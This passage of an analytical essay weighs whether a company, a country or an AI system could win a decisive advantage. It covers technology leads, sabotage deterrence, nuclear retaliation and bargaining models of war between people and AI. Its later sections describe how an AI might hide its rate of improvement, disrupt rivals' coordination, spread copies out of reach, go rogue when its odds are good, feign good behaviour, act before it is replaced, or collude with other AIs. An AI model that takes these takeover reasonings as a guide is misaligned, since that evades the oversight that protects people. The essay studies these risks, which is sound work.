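Some AI companies have recently grown about as fast as the imaginary project. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold (Clubic, "It surprised us", May 2026). At that rate, revenue doubles about every two months. Reuters put the company's annualised revenue above 65 billion dollars by the end of July ("Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says", August 2026), which is roughly a twentieth of 1 percent of world output.

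But high revenue doesn't by itself give a company political or military power. Walmart takes in about ten times as much as Anthropic, and it has little control over anyone except its employees. Anthropic has to spend much of its revenue on chips and data centres, its customers can switch to a competitor, and its government can tax or regulate it. Growth this fast also tends to slow as a company runs out of new customers.

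Even an AI that did most of the world's work would not necessarily be a single power. KatjaGrace points out that different people may control its copies. If a law firm and its opponent both used copies, each side's copies would work for that side. The AI's developer would therefore gain much less control than one might expect from the total amount of work the AI did. This would change if the copies were secretly loyal to the developer or to each other.

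### Leads in time and leads in ideas

A project might not need half the world's resources if its technology were far enough ahead. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that this could happen even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) restates the argument roughly as follows:

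1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has been enough for dominance.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years is enough.
3. Leads of that length are reasonably common today.
4. The leading project has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for a few years.

In the same review, Kokotajlo withdrew his argument for the last step. He had confused a lead measured in time with a lead measured in ideas.

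Suppose the rest of the world discovers 100 important ideas a year, and the leading project has 300 that nobody else knows. That is a lead of three years, and a 30-year lead would take 3,000 secret ideas. Now everyone's research speeds up tenfold. A lead of 3,000 ideas is worth only three years, as step 2 says, but the project's 300 ideas are now worth less than four months. To keep its three-year lead, it has to find 2,700 more ideas and keep them secret. That is as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been at the old pace. (The numbers are invented, but Kokotajlo makes the same comparison.)

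He concluded that, to the extent that many projects contribute to progress, a strong automatic force works against any one project gaining a decisive advantage. A project that did much of the research itself could still pull ahead. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Automated research might let one project outgrow its rivals before they acted. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the project would do a decade of AI development in a year. A rival that automated its research six months later would start years of progress behind, unless it could steal the results.

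Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Starting size makes a large difference at moderate growth rates. A country with a quarter of the world's resources would have half of them in less than five years if it grew by 30 percent a year and everyone else grew by 3 percent. A company that started with 0.1 percent would need about 30 years at the same rates. Kokotajlo replied that he imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. He thinks AI systems would probably have taken over the company first.

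### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 war over Kuwait to illustrate what a technological lead can do. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. (Some estimates of the Iraqi dead are much lower.)

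Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's was in the Gulf War. If progress were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

The 1991 Gulf War shows that an army can win overwhelmingly without miraculous technology. But the United States had spent many years building its weapons and training people to use them, and the coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. A country with designs for better weapons still has to make them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make them quickly, so his comparison depends on how soon anyone could build such factories.

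The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the coalition's technology was so effective in the 1991 Gulf War partly because Iraqi soldiers made basic mistakes, such as digging in their tanks badly. A more competent enemy would probably have lost too, but the coalition would have suffered many more casualties. The coalition was also trying to drive an army out of a desert, which brute force can achieve. A similar lead in technology did not let the United States choose who would govern Afghanistan.

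Theft could also shrink a two-year lead to weeks. Aschenbrenner himself complained that American AI companies had such poor security that China could steal their key algorithms, or even a finished model.

### Noticing in time

Rivals do not have to match a project if they can stop it. The 2026 essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* responds to a public exchange between the investor Gavin Baker and Anthropic's Amodei and Sholto Douglas. It uses "escape velocity" to mean a threshold beyond which an actor's power sustains itself. An actor can become a hegemon by crossing that threshold before threatened rivals recognise the danger, coordinate and act.

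In the essay's historical examples, Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan expanded quickly at first but then slowed enough for coalitions to form against them. By the same reasoning, a ten-year transition to superintelligence would be much less likely than a sudden one to produce a hegemon.

Whether rivals can stop the project that doubles every year depends heavily on the threshold beyond which nobody can stop it. Suppose they notice it when it has 10 percent of the world's resources, and need two years to agree and act. If the threshold is 50 percent, they have more than a year to spare. If it is 30 percent, the project gets there in about two years, which leaves them no margin. Nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether it is the same for a company as for a country. This makes the argument hard to test, because any actor that rivals stopped had, by definition, not reached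 the threshold.

The essay describes several early signs of resistance to Anthropic. Meta started a price war, the largest AI companies jointly supported open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and the American government had several disputes with Anthropic. The essay cites Anthropic's success in those disputes as evidence that the situation may be unprecedented.

This evidence is weak. Companies in every industry cut prices to compete with a successful rival, and a government that loses a dispute with a company has not yet tried to take the company over. The essay also acknowledges that Anthropic's potential opponents together still have more power than it does. The essay suggests tracking companies' recurring revenue and each country's share of AI computing power, which would at least give some warning.

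An AI might also be able to lengthen the time its rivals need to act. A commenter under KatjaGrace's guide suggested that an AI could attack its opponents' ability to coordinate, as the Italian mafia does by targeting crucial people in the police. Qin used bribes and rumours for much the same purpose.

Governments could save time by agreeing beforehand which projects would count as dangerous and who would act against them. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a government can nationalise the most successful project more easily than it can ban all of them. Nationalisation would keep a company from outgrowing its own government, but it would leave that government with a lead over every other country.

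### Threatened sabotage

A government may be able to sabotage an AI project in another country, even though it cannot nationalise it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly aggressive steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. It could spy on the project, then secretly tamper with its training data, perhaps through a blackmailed insider. It could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants with cyberweapons and, as a later step, bomb the data centres. The project's owner might put everything underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and cost several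 hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished, and insiders could still betray the project.

To make the threat less likely to cause a war by accident, they recommend that states explain in advance what they would do at each stage. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities, and they want states to let rivals inspect projects so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

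The main objection is that the threatened state has to act before it knows whether it is in danger. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, whereas sabotage has to happen while the rival's project is unfinished and may look much like a commercial one. If the state waits for clear evidence, it may act too late, but if it attacks every large project, it will start conflicts over commercial products such as chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

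Sabotage may also only delay a project, because its staff would still know how to build the AI. If the attackers destroy one data centre after the finished model has spread to several others, they may gain nothing. The threat of sabotage probably works best against a single enormous training run in a known place. It would be less effective against progress that came mostly from better software, or against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

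### Racing or holding back

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons people give for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If so, rival governments have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

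The country that builds such a system could also lose control of it, and by assumption the system can defeat a superpower's armed forces. If the country keeps control, the few people who direct the system could overthrow its democracy. Racing makes both dangers more likely because it rewards haste and secrecy.

Katzke and Futerman see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose each of two countries gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability $q$ expects $4q$ from restraint and $3q + (1-q)$ from racing. It should therefore hold back if $q$ is above one half, and inspections could raise $q$.

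If winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3 (these numbers are also invented), each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The argument therefore depends on victory being as dangerous for the winner as it claims. A leader who is confident of controlling the system, or who cares more about dominance than safety, may value winning more highly.

Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary AI, which would make inspection easier. But companies now develop their strongest models and sell them to the public, often using the same kinds of data centre for both. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and many co-authors, describes a scenario in which the United States and China are extremely open with each other about AI research to prevent a race. Openness makes it harder to race in secret, but it also gives each side more to copy and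 sabotage.

### What middle powers could do

Countries that are not building the most advanced AI could also try to slow a leader down. According to the essay on escape velocity, a fast transition would favour the United States, while one that lasts decades would give China and the middle powers time to join forces.

Some middle powers control things that every large project needs. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. An embargo would hurt a project that was still growing by buying chips, though the chips it already had might last for years. If the project in the last row of the table could no longer get chips, it would have to stop doubling its computing power that month and rely on better software instead.

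However, these countries depend heavily on the United States, the state most likely to be in the lead. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and the Netherlands has restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China partly because of American pressure. They have more reason to join an embargo against China than one against the United States. Each would also lose a great deal of money by stopping sales, and would want the others to stop first.

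### Nuclear retaliation

A nuclear power with a secure second-strike capability can retaliate even after a surprise attack has destroyed most of its weapons. This threat is probably the most serious obstacle to conquering such a country quickly. Katzke and Futerman therefore count the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation as a condition for any decisive military advantage.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible within a couple of years. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, huge numbers of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide.

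The main objection is that the attacker would have to succeed almost completely. Suppose a country could fire 200 warheads in retaliation, and the attacker has an independent chance of stopping each one.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Even at 99.9 percent, the attacker has nearly one chance in five of losing at least one city. The real chances would not be independent, because a method for finding submarines might find all of them or, if flawed, miss all of them. The attacker could not test the whole plan beforehand. If the intended victim saw early signs of trouble, it could hide weapons in new places or prepare to launch them sooner, which would also make an accidental war more likely.

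The threat of nuclear retaliation does not deter everything a rival might do. A government is very unlikely to start a nuclear war because a rival's companies are taking over its markets, or because someone shut down its power grid and nobody can prove who did it. Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" for superiority that lets a state subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence. An AI acting for itself might have no cities or population to protect. It would still need electricity and chips, so a nuclear war could destroy it, but if its copies were running in many countries, a government would not know where to aim.

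### Why people and an AI might fail to agree

Most conflicts of interest do not end in war, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided. The philosopher Simon Goldstein asks in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* whether this would also be true between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power.

He uses the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning everything, and war destroys 20 percent of it, each expects to get 40 percent from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40 percent to going to war.

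They may still fight if they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 70 percent and people put theirs at 60. The AI expects 0.56 from war and people expect 0.48. These add up to more than there is to divide, so no peaceful division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has seen a war of this kind. Both sides also have reasons to bluff.

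Rapid growth causes a different problem. Suppose people would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10 percent chance next year. There is 1 unit to divide each year, and the winner of a war this year gets both years' units. War again destroys 20 percent.

1. By fighting now, people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44.
2. If they wait, the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war next year, so it will not accept less than that.
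3. People then get at most 0.28 next year. Even if the AI gives them everything this year, their total is only 1.28.

So people do better by attacking, although a war leaves less for the two sides together. (The calculation is an illustration and does not come from Goldstein.) The AI would promise them more next year, but it could not make them believe the promise. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to hide how fast it was improving. The two sides would struggle to compromise on the improvement itself, because every concession would change what each could demand later.

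A war might also be hard to limit once it began. Human armies sometimes spare cities or stop at a river because each side expects the other to recognise the same limit. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory to spare in return. His proposals include measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions.

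In the model, "AI" is one side with common aims, which may be wrong. Goldstein acknowledges that the model also stops being useful if the AI becomes vastly stronger than people, because the AI would then lose very little in a war and have no reason to bargain.

### When would an AI take the risk?

An AI would also have to decide whether trying to seize power was worth it. Carlsmith compares the AI's best plan for going rogue with its best alternative. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money, objects to lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

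An AI's choice can be put in the same terms. Let $s$ be the chance of success, $V$ the value of success to the AI, $I$ its dislike of what it would have to do on the way, $F$ the value of failure and $N$ the value of behaving normally. Leaving out any dislike it would feel in the failed attempts, it should go rogue if

$$s(V-I) + (1-s)F > N$$

With $V = 100$, $I = 0$, $F = 0$ and $N = 60$, the AI needs a chance of success above 60 percent. If it dislikes deceiving people enough to make $I$ equal to 20, it needs 75 percent. If it is also fairly content and $N$ is 79, it needs almost 99 percent. (All these values are invented.)

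Carlsmith points out that much of the classic literature imagines an AI that can take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly has to worry about failure and can probably find a method it does not object to, so a slight preference for being in charge is enough to make it try. A weaker AI could be stopped from trying by its contentment with its situation or its objections to the available methods. Rivals, monitors and police would therefore protect people even if they could not make a takeover impossible, because many possible AI systems would not attempt one with only a 50 percent chance of success.

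An AI that expected its chances of success to improve could weaken this protection by behaving well until they were very good. But an AI that expected a newer model to replace it within months could not wait that long, and might try at poor odds. Companies replace their models often, so some early attempts may come from systems that are not very likely to succeed. Those attempts would warn people if they noticed and understood them.

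### Would rival AIs balance or collude?

AI systems with different aims might oppose one another, as states sometimes do. A commenter on KatjaGrace's guide quoted a 2007 talk in which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that people probably could not monitor much faster and more powerful AI systems, but that other AI systems could. He thought each system would want the others to obey a common constitution, because it could be the victim if another broke it.

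The example of the men with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 somewhat supports this hope. Suppose people have a strength of 5, one AI has 4 and another has 3. The two AIs could remove people from power together, but the stronger AI would then have more than half of the remaining strength and could remove the weaker one. The weaker AI should therefore refuse to join, even if it doesn't particularly care about people.

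This protection depends on the AIs being unable to make binding promises. If they could read each other's code, or jointly build a successor that pursued both their aims in agreed proportions, the weaker AI would have much less to fear from the stronger one. Nobody has shown that AI systems could do either reliably. Even without binding promises, they might collude if each believed it was the stronger partner, as Zinoviev wrongly did when he helped Stalin.

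Commenters on the escape velocity essay expect copies of one company's AI to coordinate much better with each other than with other companies' systems. Customers might then prefer whichever AI their business partners already use, and too few independent AIs could eventually remain to balance against the largest. The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about how rival companies' systems would behave, because all the agents came from one developer.

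Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid a situation in which a single AI could easily take over the world. He expects it to be much harder to avoid one in which people keep power only because AI systems choose not to seize it or because active efforts to restrain those systems succeed. One such effort would be to reward any AI that reported another's plans to seize power. An AI would accept the offer only if it expected people to stay powerful enough to deliver the reward.
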